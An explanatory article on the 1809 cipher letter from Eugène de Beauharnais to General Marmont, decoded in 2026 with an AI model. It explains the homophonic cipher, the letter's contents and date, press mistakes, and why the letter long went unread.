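# The 1809 cipher letter to Napoleon's general Marmont, decoded with AI in 2026

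## What was decoded, by whom, and what kind of cipher was it?

The Marmont letter is a French military letter from March 1809, written almost entirely in cipher. Eugène de Beauharnais, Napoleon's stepson and viceroy in Italy, addressed it to General Auguste de Marmont, whose army was in Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. On 30 September 2026, engineer Carter Church announced that GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, had deciphered the letter in about six hours from one poor scan. The letter describes where the French and allied armies were shortly before Austria went to war with France.

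The letter opens with one line of ordinary French, followed by 24 rows of two-digit numbers, stray letters and invented symbols. It was still on the standard list of unsolved historical ciphers when Church took it up. *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) gives a full working reading of the rows, with a publicly downloadable script that regenerates it.

### The people and the model

Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer at the American cybersecurity company SentinelOne, had never broken a cipher before. In The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story, he said he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. The six hours in the headlines are the model's running time. Church also spent some evenings going over the result and then asked an outside expert to verify it, so the whole job probably took days. According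 to the same story, it might have taken weeks without digital tools.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, is a general-purpose system that people also use for writing, programming and research. Decoding the Marmont letter required it to examine an image and to write and run a program. According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, Church gave it one prompt and one image.

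The outside expert was Satoshi Tomokiyo, a 58-year-old Japanese patent engineer who runs Cryptiana, a website on historical ciphers. Many amateur codebreakers use its list of unsolved ciphers to find a problem to work on. Tomokiyo adds to the list steadily. In October 2025 he announced on his blog that he had added a 1657 letter to a French general in Flanders, and he posted his own transcription for anyone who wanted to try it. Church found the Marmont letter on the list under the title "Encoded Letter to Marshal Marmont (1807)", although the letter dates from 1809. Tomokiyo has since marked the entry as solved, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

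### How the news spread

Church's write-up is dated 18 September 2026, but the press noticed it only after he posted about it on X on 30 September. Live Science's article and Euronews' *AI decodes 217-year-old Napoleonic letter in 6 hours* (2026) both appeared on 2 October, and technology sites followed on 4 October. A French account, Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026), came out on 6 October and quotes several lines of the deciphered text. News outlets around the world carried AFP's story on 16 October. Retellings were still appearing on 24 October, when The News International published one.

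The many articles add little to the evidence, because most of them rely on what Church himself wrote. AFP and Live Science did some reporting of their own. AFP spoke to Tomokiyo as well as Church, and Live Science asked a historian for an opinion. The later retellings are less careful. For instance, Napoleon ordered that the letter travel with "un officier intelligent" (an intelligent officer), but The News International calls him an intelligence officer.

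### Codes, ciphers and keys

Tyson (2026) called the system a "code" in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, written for the site Tom's Hardware, while Euronews called it a "cypher". Codebreakers distinguish between the two terms, although they are interchangeable in everyday English.

The Marmont system mixes cipher and code, as many old military systems did. A cipher replaces the letters of a message with other signs according to a fixed rule, while a code replaces whole words or phrases. The French word *général* needs seven signs in a cipher, one for each letter, but only one in a code. Church counts 155 distinct signs in the letter, of which 29 stand for whole words, including *de*, *que*, *vous* and *général*. Most of the others stand for letters, so "cipher" is the better name for the system.

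The plaintext is the readable message, and the ciphertext is its enciphered form. The key is a table showing which sign stands for which letter, syllable or word. Part of such a table survives in this case. *Code entre Eugène de Beauharnais et le Général Grammont*, on the website of ARCSI, a French association of cipher specialists, has the date 1809 at the top. "Grammont" is apparently a slip for Marmont, and the table seems to be the one by the historian Daniel Tant from which the decipherment started. It gives 22 for A, 73 for H, and either 47 or a small triangle for C. A column lower down lists common words, including *général* and *vous*, but the cells beside them are empty.

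A recipient with the complete key only has to look up each sign in its table and write down what it stands for. A codebreaker has to work out the table from the ciphertext alone.

Before the codebreaking can begin, someone has to transcribe the handwriting into a list of signs that a person or a program can work on. A mark is one written character on the page, with a two-digit number such as 22 counting as one. A sign is a distinct symbol, which may occur as many marks. The Marmont letter has 1,300 marks and 155 signs. To identify the signs, the transcriber must repeatedly decide whether two slightly different squiggles are the same symbol written in a hurry or two symbols with different meanings. If the transcriber splits one sign into two, the evidence about that sign is split as well. If two signs are merged into one, no key will fit.

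Researchers usually treat transcription and decipherment as separate problems. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a case study of how well ChatGPT handles old encrypted postcards, divides the work this way. Church remarks that the two are often separate careers, which is part of why he thought it worth reporting that one model had done both.

### Why counting the signs does not work

The oldest general method for breaking a cipher is frequency analysis, which means counting how often each sign appears. Some letters are much more common than others. In English, E is the most common and Z, Q and X are the rarest, according to an article carried by Hiru News. If a cipher gives every letter exactly one sign, each sign appears as often as the letter it stands for. The codebreaker guesses that the most frequent sign is E, tries the next few common letters on the next few signs, and soon has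 enough fragments of words to guess the rest.

Cipher designers also knew this, and one of their answers was the homophonic cipher, in which a common letter has several signs and the writer may use any of them. An invented example shows how this changes the counts.

Suppose the letter E makes up 15% of French text (the figure is only for illustration). A message of 1,000 letters will then contain about 150 Es. A simple cipher always replaces E with the same sign, such as 40, so that sign will appear about 150 times and be easy to spot by counting.

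Now suppose that E has five signs: 11, 26, 40, 58 and 93. The clerk enciphering the message uses them in turn, so each appears about 30 times, or 3% of the total. Suppose also that a much less common letter makes up 3% of the text and has only one sign, 72, which therefore also appears about 30 times. The codebreaker now has six signs with roughly equal counts, and he can't tell from the counts that five of them stand for the same letter and the sixth for a different one.

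If a letter with frequency *f* is split evenly among *n* signs, each sign has frequency *f*/*n*. To make all the signs about equally common, the designer gives each letter a number of signs roughly proportional to its frequency, with many for E and one for a rare letter like K.

The homophonic cipher also hides patterns inside words. If 72 stands for T, the simple cipher turns *été* (French for "summer"), written without its accents, into 40-72-40, and a codebreaker can see that the word begins and ends with the same letter. The homophonic cipher might turn it into 11-72-58, which hides the repetition. The recipient can still decode the word because his table lists all five signs for E.

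Real ciphers could use more signs per letter than the toy example. Hiru News describes a letter from the Thirty Years' War whose writer, von Wandersleben, used up to eight different symbols for E. Church's figures allow a rough estimate for the Marmont letter. Of the 155 signs, 29 stand for words and two more for a double S, which leaves 124. If nearly all of those stand for letters, an alphabet of about two dozen letters has around five signs per letter on average. Tant's partial table gives only one sign for E (35), which suggests how much of the key was missing.

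The letter is also short for a cipher with so many signs. It has 1,300 marks and 155 different signs, so each sign occurs about eight times on average. That would make frequency counts unreliable even without the homophones.

The cipher is still not a strong one. A homophonic cipher hides how often each letter occurs but keeps the letters in order, and French letters follow one another in predictable patterns. The program that GPT-6 Astra ran on the letter used those patterns. In a post on X, which Linternaute quotes in French, Church wrote that the cipher is not difficult and that cryptographers could easily have broken it given the time and energy. He sees the main work as combining transcription, cataloguing and translation with the codebreaking.

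### Two things the headlines got wrong

Several outlets wrongly attributed the letter to Napoleon. Bored Panda made the mistake in its title, *After Remaining Undeciphered For Over 200 Years, A Letter From Napoleon*. The Swiss site Blick published AFP's *L'IA résout une énigme napoléonienne indéchiffrable depuis 200 ans* (2026) under a summary that described a coded letter "de Napoléon". IT之家 reported in its Chinese retelling, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra破解拿破仑1809年密信，揭示战前军事部署* (2026), that Napoleon wrote the letter himself on 16 March 1809.

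On 16 March, Napoleon ordered Eugène to send Marmont a letter in cipher setting out the positions of the armies. The surviving letter is Eugène's answer to that order or, as Church puts it more cautiously, one written to exactly that order. Its author refers to the instructions "que sa Majesté m'a chargé de vous donner" (which His Majesty has charged me to give you), and Napoleon would hardly write that about himself. The letter cannot date from 16 March either, because its first line mentions earlier letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the current month. If that month is March, Eugène wrote it on the 20th at the earliest.

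The other mistake is calling the letter "unread" without explaining that this can only mean unread by modern scholars. Live Science wrote that the decipherment lets us read the letter "for the first time", and Church wrote that for 217 years nobody alive could read it. Taken literally, that would include Marmont, but Eugène expected Marmont to have the key, and Napoleon would have had little reason to order a cipher that his own general could not read. The letter became unreadable to others because the complete key did not survive.

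Even then, the claim is somewhat overstated. The first line was never in cipher, and Tant's table already covered about a third of the marks. The News International was more accurate when it wrote that the letter had gone "without a full reading". There is also no record that people spent two centuries trying to decode it, and the only known reproduction of the letter dates from 1969.

Bored Panda also reports a claim by sceptics on X that someone had decoded the letter years ago, but Tomokiyo's list still had it as unsolved in September 2026.

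## What does the letter say, and why was it sent?

In the letter, Eugène tells Marmont where the French and allied armies are, who commands them and how large most of them are. He adds that Austria is heading for ruin, and that a small enemy force shouldn't frighten Marmont when the order to march comes. Napoleon wanted Marmont to know this because war was weeks away and Marmont's corps was the most likely to have to fight alone.

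### Austria prepares for war

Austria had lost a war to Napoleon in 1805 and given up much territory, including Dalmatia. By early 1809 its government was ready to fight him again. Napoleon had deposed Spain's royal family in spring 1808 and given the throne to his brother, and according to Church, Vienna concluded that Austria's ruling Habsburgs would be next. It also saw an opportunity, because many of Napoleon's best troops were tied down in Spain. An entire French corps had surrendered at Bailén, in southern Spain, in July 1808, and the war party in Vienna stressed this as evidence that the French could be beaten.

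On 8 February 1809 the Austrian government decided to go to war with France. Archduke Charles, the Emperor's younger brother and best general, had spent three years rebuilding the army. Church puts it at 340,000 regular soldiers, plus 240,000 men on paper in a new militia, the Landwehr. Austria could not assemble forces that large in secret, so by March the French knew roughly what it was planning, but not when or where it would attack.

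### Eugène and Marmont

Eugène de Beauharnais, the son of Napoleon's wife Joséphine from her first marriage, was 27 that spring. Napoleon had made him viceroy of the Kingdom of Italy in 1805 and adopted him the following year. The kingdom was a French satellite state in the north of the peninsula, with Napoleon as its king and Milan as its capital. Eugène governed it on Napoleon's behalf, and in 1809 he also commanded its main army, although he had never led an army in a campaign before.

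Auguste de Marmont was a 34-year-old artillery officer and a friend of Napoleon, whom he had served as an aide in Italy and Egypt. He had been in Dalmatia since 1806. The province, a long strip of coast mostly in present-day Croatia, formally belonged to the Kingdom of Italy, which helps explain why Napoleon sent Marmont's instructions through Eugène.

Marmont's corps was small, about 13,000 men by Napoleon's count, though Church cites a description of its troops as the "finest" in the region. But Austrian territory lay between Dalmatia and every other French army, so once war broke out Marmont could not expect reinforcements or an easy way out.

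Marmont was still a general in March 1809, and Eugène addresses him as "Monsieur le Général Marmont". Live Science and Linternaute both call him a marshal, the highest rank in Napoleon's army, but he was promoted only in July 1809, after the Battle of Wagram, as La Presse de Tunisie's *1809, l'ordre de Napoléon ; 2026, la solution* (2026) notes. The old entry on Tomokiyo's list had both his rank and the year wrong.

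Marmont is now best known for taking his corps over to the enemy in 1814, when the allied armies were at Paris. Napoleon's supporters never forgave him. He had been Duke of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) since 1808, and the French turned the title into a verb, *raguser*, meaning "to betray". Eugène, by contrast, stayed loyal until Napoleon abdicated.

### Napoleon's order

In his order of 16 March, sent to Eugène from Paris, Napoleon said the list of armies should travel "dans une lettre chiffrée et par un officier intelligent" (in a cipher letter, carried by an intelligent officer).

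A letter could travel from Italy to Dalmatia by land or by sea, and both routes were risky. The land route ran around the top of the Adriatic and through Austrian territory. Austria and France were still officially at peace in March, but Austria was about to attack, and a French officer could not count on safe passage. The sea route, from a port such as Venice or Ancona, crossed waters patrolled by British warships.

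The letter would have been very useful to Austria if intercepted. In *«Не бойтесь этого сброда»*, an article for the Russian magazine Vokrug Sveta, Себелева points out that it could have given away the whole French deployment. This mattered especially in March, because Archduke Charles was changing his plan. He had first gathered most of his army in Bohemia, north of the Danube, and then moved much of it south of the river to attack through Bavaria. The letter puts one large French force at Bayreuth and another around Ulm, some 200 kilometres apart, and an attacker would want to know about that gap.

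The cipher protected the contents if someone captured the letter, and the intelligent officer was there to prevent its capture. Napoleon doesn't say in that phrase why the officer had to be intelligent, but the job plainly called for judgement. He might have to change his route, or destroy the letter before anyone could take it. He could also answer Marmont's questions.

The letter's opening line, in unenciphered French, names Marmont and mentions three earlier letters, so a captor would have learned at once that Eugène had been writing to him about once a week. The leak was small compared with the list of armies, but a careful cipher clerk would have avoided it.

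### When did Eugène write the letter?

The letter has no full date in plain French, and the only printed reproduction gave the wrong year, 1807. Church redated it to March 1809 by comparing the deciphered text with letters that Napoleon and his commanders wrote around the same time. The closest match is the order of 16 March. According to Linternaute, Napoleon's letter to Eugène lists the same armies in the same order, with similar figures.

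The opening line mentions letters from the 8th, 14th and 20th of the current month, which narrows the date further. If Eugène was carrying out an order of 16 March, that month can't be earlier than March. It can't be April either, because by 20 April the war had begun and Eugène had lost a battle, whereas he writes of the fighting as still to come. So he wrote the letter between 20 and 31 March. Church places it about two weeks before Austria invaded Bavaria on 10 April, which points to the last week of March.

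The deciphered text is itself enough to rule out March 1807, because Eugène refers to most of the commanders by their titles, and several of those titles didn't exist yet. Marshal Lefebvre became Duke of Danzig only after he captured that city in May 1807. In 1808, Marshals Davout and Masséna received the titles that Eugène uses for them.

Russia's role in the letter doesn't fit 1807 either. Eugène counts the Russians as allies marching against Austria, but in March 1807 France and Russia were at war and had just fought the Battle of Eylau. They made peace that July. Eugène also calls Oudinot "General", which suggests the letter was written before July 1809, when Oudinot and Marmont both became marshals. Together, the names and titles put the letter between 1808 and the summer of 1809.

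All these clues were in the enciphered part, so whoever first dated the letter to 1807 could not have used them. The heading of Tant's partial key on the ARCSI website gave the correct year, but the mistaken name "Grammont" made it harder to connect the key with this letter.

### The armies in the letter

After the opening, Eugène goes through the armies one by one. Себелева's Russian translation gives the commanders, places and most of the numbers for the forces in Germany and Poland. A 2026 reprint of Euronews' article on the Jordanian site Ammon News quotes the passage on Italy and Dalmatia in English. The last column of this table gives rough modern estimates of each commander's strength when the fighting began in April.

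| Commander | Troops and position | Strength in the letter | Rough strength in April 1809 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre, "Duke of Danzig" | Bavarians at Munich and Passau | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Poniatowski | Poles on the Vistula | 30,000 | 15,000 in the field |
| Bernadotte, "Prince of Ponte-Corvo" | Saxons in front of Dresden | no figure | under 20,000 |
| Davout, "Duke of Auerstädt" | French at Bayreuth | 80,000 | 60,000 |
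| Masséna, "Duke of Rivoli" | Ulm and Donauwörth | 60,000 | just under 40,000 |
| Oudinot | an elite corps | 40,000 | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| Eugène himself | the army of Friuli | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| Marmont | the corps in Dalmatia | no figure | 10,000 to 14,000 |

Bavaria was France's most exposed ally because it bordered Austria. Munich is its capital, and Passau is on the Austrian border, where the River Inn joins the Danube. François Joseph Lefebvre, a French marshal, commanded Bavarian troops. Eugène was married to the King of Bavaria's daughter.

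Prince Józef Poniatowski commanded the army of the Duchy of Warsaw, a Polish state that Napoleon had created in 1807. Eugène writes that he is camped on the River Vistula and threatening Kraków. Austria had taken Kraków, the old Polish royal city, when it and its neighbours divided Poland in the 1790s.

Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, who later became King of Sweden, commanded the army of Saxony, another German ally. The army stood in front of Dresden, the Saxon capital, a short march from Austrian Bohemia.

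Louis-Nicolas Davout, probably Napoleon's most capable marshal, commanded the largest French force. His title came from Auerstedt, where he had beaten the main Prussian army in 1806. Bayreuth is in present-day northern Bavaria, near the Bohemian border. Ulm and Donauwörth are further south-west, on the upper Danube. André Masséna, who commanded there, had made his name in Napoleon's first Italian campaign and took his title from the victory at Rivoli in 1797. Nicolas Oudinot's corps was called "elite" because much of it came from the picked companies of other regiments.

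Friuli is the north-eastern corner of Italy, on what was then the Austrian border, so the "army of Friuli" is Eugène's own. The forces in the letter form an arc around Austria, from Poland through Saxony and Bavaria to Italy and Dalmatia. Eugène concludes that Austria "will be attacked at once on every side". He also mentions, without counting them, more reserves forming in the rear.

He also gives the enemy's positions, which La Presse de Tunisie lists as Laybach (now Ljubljana, the capital of Slovenia) and Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg, all in present-day Austria. The first three most concerned Eugène and Marmont, because Archduke John, another of the Austrian Emperor's brothers, was assembling the army there that would invade Italy. Laybach was also on the obvious road from Dalmatia to Vienna, which Marmont would have to take to join the main army.

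### How accurate was the briefing?

The positions are believable for late March, but the numbers are too high. The six strengths in the letter add up to 330,000 men, not counting the Saxons or Marmont's own corps, while estimates for the same forces total around 240,000. These estimates are approximate, and historians differ on whether to include the sick, the garrisons and the men still on the road. But every figure in the letter is higher than the estimate, some by a wide margin, and Poniatowski had perhaps half the field army that Eugène credited him with.

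Eugène probably didn't invent these numbers, since the ones in Napoleon's order are similar. Napoleon may have been counting recruits and reinforcements who had yet to arrive, which would be natural before the war had started. He also had reason to overstate his strength, because the briefing was meant to encourage a general who might soon be surrounded, and 330,000 men looks much better than 240,000 against an Austrian regular army of 340,000.

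The statement about Russia is more misleading than the numbers. Eugène wrote, "Les Russes marchent contre l'Autriche" (the Russians are marching against Austria). Tsar Alexander was formally Napoleon's ally and had promised to help if Austria attacked, but he did not want Austria destroyed and let Vienna know. His troops crossed into Austrian Poland only in June and did almost no fighting. If Marmont took the sentence literally, he was expecting Russian help that didn't exist.

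### "Un rassemblement de canailles"

The letter only tells Marmont how to behave when he receives an order to march ("alors que vous recevrez ordre de marcher") and does not itself order him to move. The actual instructions were in Eugène's earlier letters, so he begins by checking that Marmont has them.

When the order comes, Marmont must not let himself be intimidated by "quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles" (a few troops or a gathering of rabble). Linternaute reads this as reassurance for an isolated commander. It can also be read as a warning from Eugène that a few battalions and some militia would be no excuse for getting held up. Marmont had few men and a long way to go, and a cautious general in his place might have let a weak enemy force pin him down on the coast. Napoleon needed him to tie up Austrian troops or to break through and join the main army.

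The contempt seems to have come from Napoleon. His order to Eugène ends on the same point, but the printed text breaks off mid-phrase, at "par une poignée de…" (by a handful of…). *Секретное письмо Наполеона из 1809-го взломала нейросеть* (2026), in the Russian history magazine Родина, dates the order's publication to 1865 and says the deciphered letter has now made the ending clear: a gathering of rabble.

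This goes a little too far. La Presse de Tunisie describes the match more carefully, as a paraphrase that helps explain the broken phrase without proving which word Napoleon used. Eugène wrote "rassemblement" where Napoleon had "poignée", so he was not copying word for word. "Une poignée de canailles" would be good French and sounds like Napoleon, but he may have written something ruder that his stepson toned down.

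It's also unclear why the printed text stops there. The 1860s edition of Napoleon's correspondence was a project of his nephew, Napoleon III, and its editors left out material they thought would embarrass the family, so they may have cut an insult here. If they did, Eugène had seen the whole phrase, and his version is good evidence of its meaning. The original manuscript of the order, if it survives, could show the exact word.

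### What happened next

Austria attacked first, on 10 April 1809, when Archduke Charles crossed the Inn into Bavaria and Archduke John invaded Italy. A third Austrian army entered the Duchy of Warsaw a few days later. Eugène had told Marmont that Austria would be attacked on every side at once, but for the first week Austria did most of the attacking.

The French in Germany were badly spread out, and Napoleon was still in Paris. On 17 April he reached Donauwörth, one of the two towns where the letter places Masséna, and took command. Within a week he had beaten Charles in a series of battles in Bavaria, and on 13 May he took Vienna.

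Eugène had a worse start. On 16 April, about three weeks after he had assured Marmont of the strength of the army of Friuli, Archduke John defeated him at Sacile, where only about half of Eugène's men were present. John then drove him far back into Italy, which left Marmont even more isolated. Eugène recovered once the Austrian defeats in Bavaria forced John to retreat, and in May he followed John into Austria.

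At the end of April, an Austrian force of about 8,000 men under General Stoichewich attacked Marmont along the River Zrmanja, on the northern edge of Dalmatia. Many of these men were militia and soldiers from Austria's Croatian border regiments, who may be the kind of opponents Napoleon and Eugène had in mind. They held Marmont up for about two weeks. In the middle of May he broke through and captured Stoichewich, then fought his way north along the coast and reached Laybach at the beginning of June. He continued via Graz to Napoleon's army outside Vienna, having covered more than 500 kilometres, much of it through mountains. He arrived in time for the Battle of Wagram on 5 and 6 July.

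Себелева says in one sentence that Marmont received the information, joined Napoleon, distinguished himself at Wagram and got his marshal's baton. The order of events is right, but the sentence makes the letter sound more decisive than it probably was. Marmont could advance in May because the Austrians were losing elsewhere, and a list of positions from March was of little use by then. He also did little at Wagram, where Napoleon kept his corps mostly in reserve. Napoleon promoted him after the pursuit that followed, in which Marmont caught up with the retreating Austrians at Znaim. Oudinot and General Macdonald became marshals at the same time, and people joked that Marmont was chosen out of friendship, while Macdonald was France's choice and Oudinot the army's.

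Eugène's prediction that Austria "court à sa perte" (is heading for ruin) was more accurate than his details. Austria made peace in October 1809 and gave up lands with about three and a half million people. It kept only one of the four places where Eugène had located its troops, Klagenfurt. Kraków went to the Duchy of Warsaw. Laybach became the capital of a new French territory, the Illyrian Provinces, with Marmont as its first governor.

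### What does the letter add to the record?

The letter adds little to the military history of 1809. Napoleon's order to Eugène, in print since the nineteenth century, contains the same list of armies with similar numbers. That order shows how Napoleon saw his forces in mid-March, and the armies' own records contain better figures for April.

The letter is more useful as evidence about the three men. It shows that Eugène carried out Napoleon's order promptly and kept close to what he had been told. More importantly, it shows that just before the war, he and Napoleon wanted Marmont to believe that the French side was about a third stronger than it really was and that Russia was on its way. If the letter reached Marmont, this is relevant to judging his decisions that spring.

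Historians also get a corrected date and a good clue to how Napoleon's incomplete sentence ended. The date is the more certain of the two. The letter made no sense when dated to 1807, because Eugène would have been describing a war that nobody was about to fight. It fits clearly in late March 1809, after the order of 16 March and the three earlier letters to Marmont, and shortly before the invasion.

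## Why did the letter stay unread for 217 years?

Hardly anyone tried to read the letter, although codebreakers of Napoleon's time could break this type of cipher by hand. As far as anyone knows, nobody printed a copy until 1969, so for the first 160 years only someone with the original could have tried. After that, the only printed copy was a picture with the wrong year and no transcription.

### Small ciphers and large ones

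Napoleon's armies used small and large ciphers. Two commanders who often wrote to each other might share a small one, a table of 150 or 200 signs that mostly stood for single letters. The large ones had over a thousand numbers for words, syllables and places, and Napoleon used them with the generals who commanded whole armies.

The French had once been very good at ciphers. Lehning (2020), in *Le déclin de l'art de chiffrer sous Napoléon*, credits the Rossignols, a family of royal cipher experts in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. He thinks the skill died out in the Revolution with the end of the *cabinet noir*, the office that secretly opened people's letters, because its experts had taught one another for generations. The armies that followed habitually enciphered only the parts of a letter they wanted to keep secret. This saved the clerk time, but the French words around an enciphered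 passage often reveal what it says. Some of the small ciphers were weak in any case because they had just one sign per letter. Lehning says it would be no exaggeration to call all the French ciphers small, given how people used them.

His example is an order of September 1813 from Marshal Berthier, Napoleon's chief of staff. The army sent its dispatches in several copies, and the enemy often captured more than one. One copy of this order is almost entirely in cipher, but the clerk left long stretches of the other in French. The numbers go no higher than 177, so the cipher was apparently small.

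Lehning works through what an enemy with both copies could do. In the second copy, the order for the marshal to go "le plus tôt possible" (as soon as possible) is in French and is followed by the numbers 167-138-169. A French reader would expect *sur* ("to" or "towards") and a place next, so 167 is probably S, 138 U and 169 R. A place name near the end finishes in 35-U-R-81. The campaign was in Germany, so the ending should be "burg", which makes 35 B and 81 G.

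The enemy can now turn to the first copy. Its opening numbers must mean "vous vous", because the other copy has those words in plain French at the same point. This reveals the signs for V and O and a separate sign for the pair VO. Lehning continues in this way until he has deciphered the names of the towns Coburg and Jena and the whole order, which sends the marshal to the River Saale.

### The Clarke dispatch of 1812

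The large ciphers were much harder to break. One example is a dispatch that the collector Karsten Hansky bought in an online auction in 2021 from an American dealer, who had found it at an estate sale. Hansky (2021) explains in *A dispatch from the French Minister of War Clarke to General Caffarelli* that Henri Clarke wrote it in Paris on 19 October 1812. Napoleon was in Russia and had left Clarke, his minister of war, in charge of writing to the armies in Spain. Clarke told Caffarelli, who commanded one of those armies, that two others had joined up near Valencia and should by now be marching on the River Tagus, which would threaten the British general Wellington from the south.

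Most of the dispatch is in ordinary French, but three passages are in numbers. Cryptiana's *Transcoding of Message in Code by Napoleon's General (1812)* (2021) says they come from a table that the British called the Great Paris Cipher. The table began as an old diplomatic code of about 1,200 entries, and the French enlarged it to about 1,400 for the war in Spain by adding rivers, places and commanders. For example, 1383 means "Le Tage" (the Tagus). The clerk had to build other words out of pieces, so the town of Tarancón takes four numbers, for *ta*, *ra*, *n* and *con*. He wrote *dirigeant* ("heading") as *direct* and *ant*, apparently because he couldn't find the right pieces.

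The three passages contain 27 numbers, and no number occurs twice. Even the word *aux*, which appears twice in the second passage, has a different number each time. Counting how often each number occurs is therefore useless. A reader can tell from the surrounding French that the second passage is probably a date and the third a place, but could hardly deduce Tarancón from that.

The three passages are easier for modern readers because somebody wrote out the plaintext on a strip of paper and glued it to the bottom of the dispatch. Hansky thinks the recipient did this. Somebody also re-enciphered the passages with another table, number 29, and wrote the new numbers in the margin, possibly to forward the news to the division commanders. Hansky compares the sheet, which has the French text and two encipherments of it, to the Rosetta Stone, and says that nobody should have filed it in that state.

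The key also survives, as table 24 in the army archives at Vincennes, where the French specialist Jean-François Bouchaudy found it. *A coded dispatch from 1812 and its exciting story*, a post on Cipherbrain, a German blog about old ciphers, points out that the table would have been enough to read the dispatch without the strip.

George Scovell, an officer on Wellington's staff, had neither the strip nor the table. He spent months rebuilding most of the Great Paris Cipher from captured dispatches, 41 of which are still among his papers in London. The French made this easier by mixing cipher with plain text and by sending important messages several times through country full of guerrillas. They also kept the same table until 1813, when they lost the Battle of Vitoria and Wellington's troops captured King Joseph's copies.

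### Where the 1809 cipher fits

The letter to Marmont uses a small cipher of 155 signs, about a ninth of the number in the Great Paris Cipher, and most of them stand for letters. Marmont used other small ciphers too. According to Tomokiyo's entry for the letter, he had a code of about 150 entries in 1811, when he was commanding in Spain and Portugal. Cryptiana also links to a reconstructed key for a small cipher he shared with his aide Jardet. By the usual account, Scovell broke the 1811 code in only about two days.

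The small cipher used in the 1809 letter probably served only Eugène and Marmont, so the recovered key is unlikely to decipher many other letters. The best candidates are the three earlier letters that Eugène mentions in his opening line, if they were in cipher and still exist. Live Science described the 1809 system as one that Napoleon used for secret messages to his generals, but that description better fits the Great Paris Cipher.

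The Marmont letter is harder to break than one would expect from its 155 signs, though still far easier than the Great Paris Cipher. Eugène's clerk was more careful than Clarke's or Berthier's. He enciphered the whole message apart from the opening line and one stray word in the fourteenth row, so there are no half-French sentences from which to guess a *sur* or a date. He also had several signs for the common letters. And a modern codebreaker has only this one message to work with, while Scovell had dozens of dispatches.

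### A plate in an army journal

The letter's public history begins in 1969, when a picture of it appeared in Lieutenant-Colonel J. Vilcoq's article "Le Chiffre sous le Premier Empire". The article ran on pages 22 to 27 of the *Revue historique des Armées*, the French forces' history journal, with the picture after page 24. The journal rarely covered ciphers. Cavarroc's *Les articles consacrés au chiffre dans la revue historique des armées* lists only six articles on them between 1946 and 1986, and the one before Vilcoq's had come out 23 years earlier.

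Vilcoq presumably wanted to show his readers what an enciphered letter of the period looked like, and a picture was enough for that even if nobody could read the letter. Church worked from that picture, and he doesn't say where the original is or whether it still exists.

For decades, anyone who wanted to see the picture had to find a copy of the journal. It is now on Persée, a free online archive of French scholarly journals that opened in 2005. The letter was therefore out of public view for 160 of the 217 years, then available only on paper for at least another 36. Amateurs have been able to find it from home for 21 years at most.

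The scan has a low resolution of 1,202 by 1,836 pixels, which Church calculates as roughly nineteen pixels per sign. Many signs are two-digit numbers, so each digit gets fewer than ten pixels. At that size, a 3 and an 8 can look almost the same, especially in a copy of a printed reproduction of old handwriting.

### An entry without the cipher text

Tomokiyo's entry for the letter included its first line, a description of the system and the remark about Marmont's code of 1811, but not the 24 rows of cipher. A visitor who wanted to try to decipher the letter had to find Vilcoq's article first.

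At least one person, Daniel Bourdeau, gave up at that point. In a few weeks he had read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from lists like Tomokiyo's, apparently with the help of AI. In his notes on this one, which Church quotes, he wrote that the ciphertext "is not published anywhere I can reach". It was on Persée, but nothing in the entry led him there. Bourdeau was experienced and seems to have had tools much like Church's, but he lacked a picture of the letter.

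Other coded letters on Cryptiana have received more help than the Marmont letter, which had no editor waiting for an answer. One is a letter that John Armstrong sent from Paris to the American Secretary of State, James Madison, in February 1808. The editor of Madison's papers at the University of Virginia asked codebreakers for help reading it, and Tomokiyo wrote an article on the code.

### Tant's partial key

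Part of the key was also online. Daniel Tant, the historian whose table gave the AI model its starting point, collects old French codes and keys, and his catalogue on the ARCSI site covers items in archives all over France. *Il déchiffre une lettre de 217 ans adressée à un général* (Imperatrice, 2026), an early report for the French site Numerama, mentioned that the model had relied on existing work, which headlines about the six hours tend to leave out.

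Church writes that Tant's table is for this cipher, but he doesn't give the table's heading. The obvious match is the "Grammont" sheet on the ARCSI site, which has the right year and sender, and the same mixture of two-digit numbers, letters and drawn symbols as the cipher letter. Its word cells are blank, like those in the table Church describes. It gives two signs for a double S, and Church found two such signs in the letter. It also lists 29 common words and phrases, if *sa Majesté* counts as one, and Church found 29 signs that stand for words. They may not be the same 29, but the five he gives as examples are all on the sheet.

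The sheet is very probably the table Church means, but neither he nor Tomokiyo confirms it, and the counts differ. Church counts 33 letter values in Tant's table, while the sheet has 38, not including the double S. Church may have left out signs that never occur in the letter, or used a different version.

The name "Grammont" may come from a misread abbreviation, though this is only a guess. French clerks often shortened *général* to "Gal", as Clarke's did in addressing "Le Gal Comte Caffarelli". In hurried handwriting, "Gal Marmont" could easily look like "Grammont".

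Because of this slip, a search for the name or the year on Tomokiyo's list would not have turned up the sheet. That may well be why nobody matched the sheet to the letter, if nobody did. Church doesn't give the slip as a reason for the delay or claim to have been the first to match them. The slip may also have mattered less than it seems, because a key is no use without a ciphertext, and Bourdeau never got as far as needing one.

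It also isn't clear where Tant got his values, because the sheet gives no source. The sheet looks more like a copy of a damaged or half-completed key than the work of someone who worked out the values from the letter. A codebreaker would soon have found several signs for E, but the sheet has only one. He would also have had little reason to list 29 words without a sign for any of them. If the sheet is a copy, the document Tant copied may still be in an archive, and a historian who found it could check the name at the top.

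### Too hard, too blurred or not worth the trouble?

The cipher's difficulty explains only a little of the delay. The Straits Times estimated that decoding the letter without digital tools would take weeks. That is a lot of work for an amateur, but people have done harder decoding by hand. Scovell's work on the Great Paris Cipher took months. In 1901 Étienne Bazeries, a French officer and the best-known codebreaker of his day, published *Les Chiffres secrets dévoilés*, a study of historical ciphers based on unpublished archive documents. Its catalogue entry lists Napoleon as one of its subjects. If someone had shown Bazeries the Marmont letter, he would probably have had a good chance of reading it.

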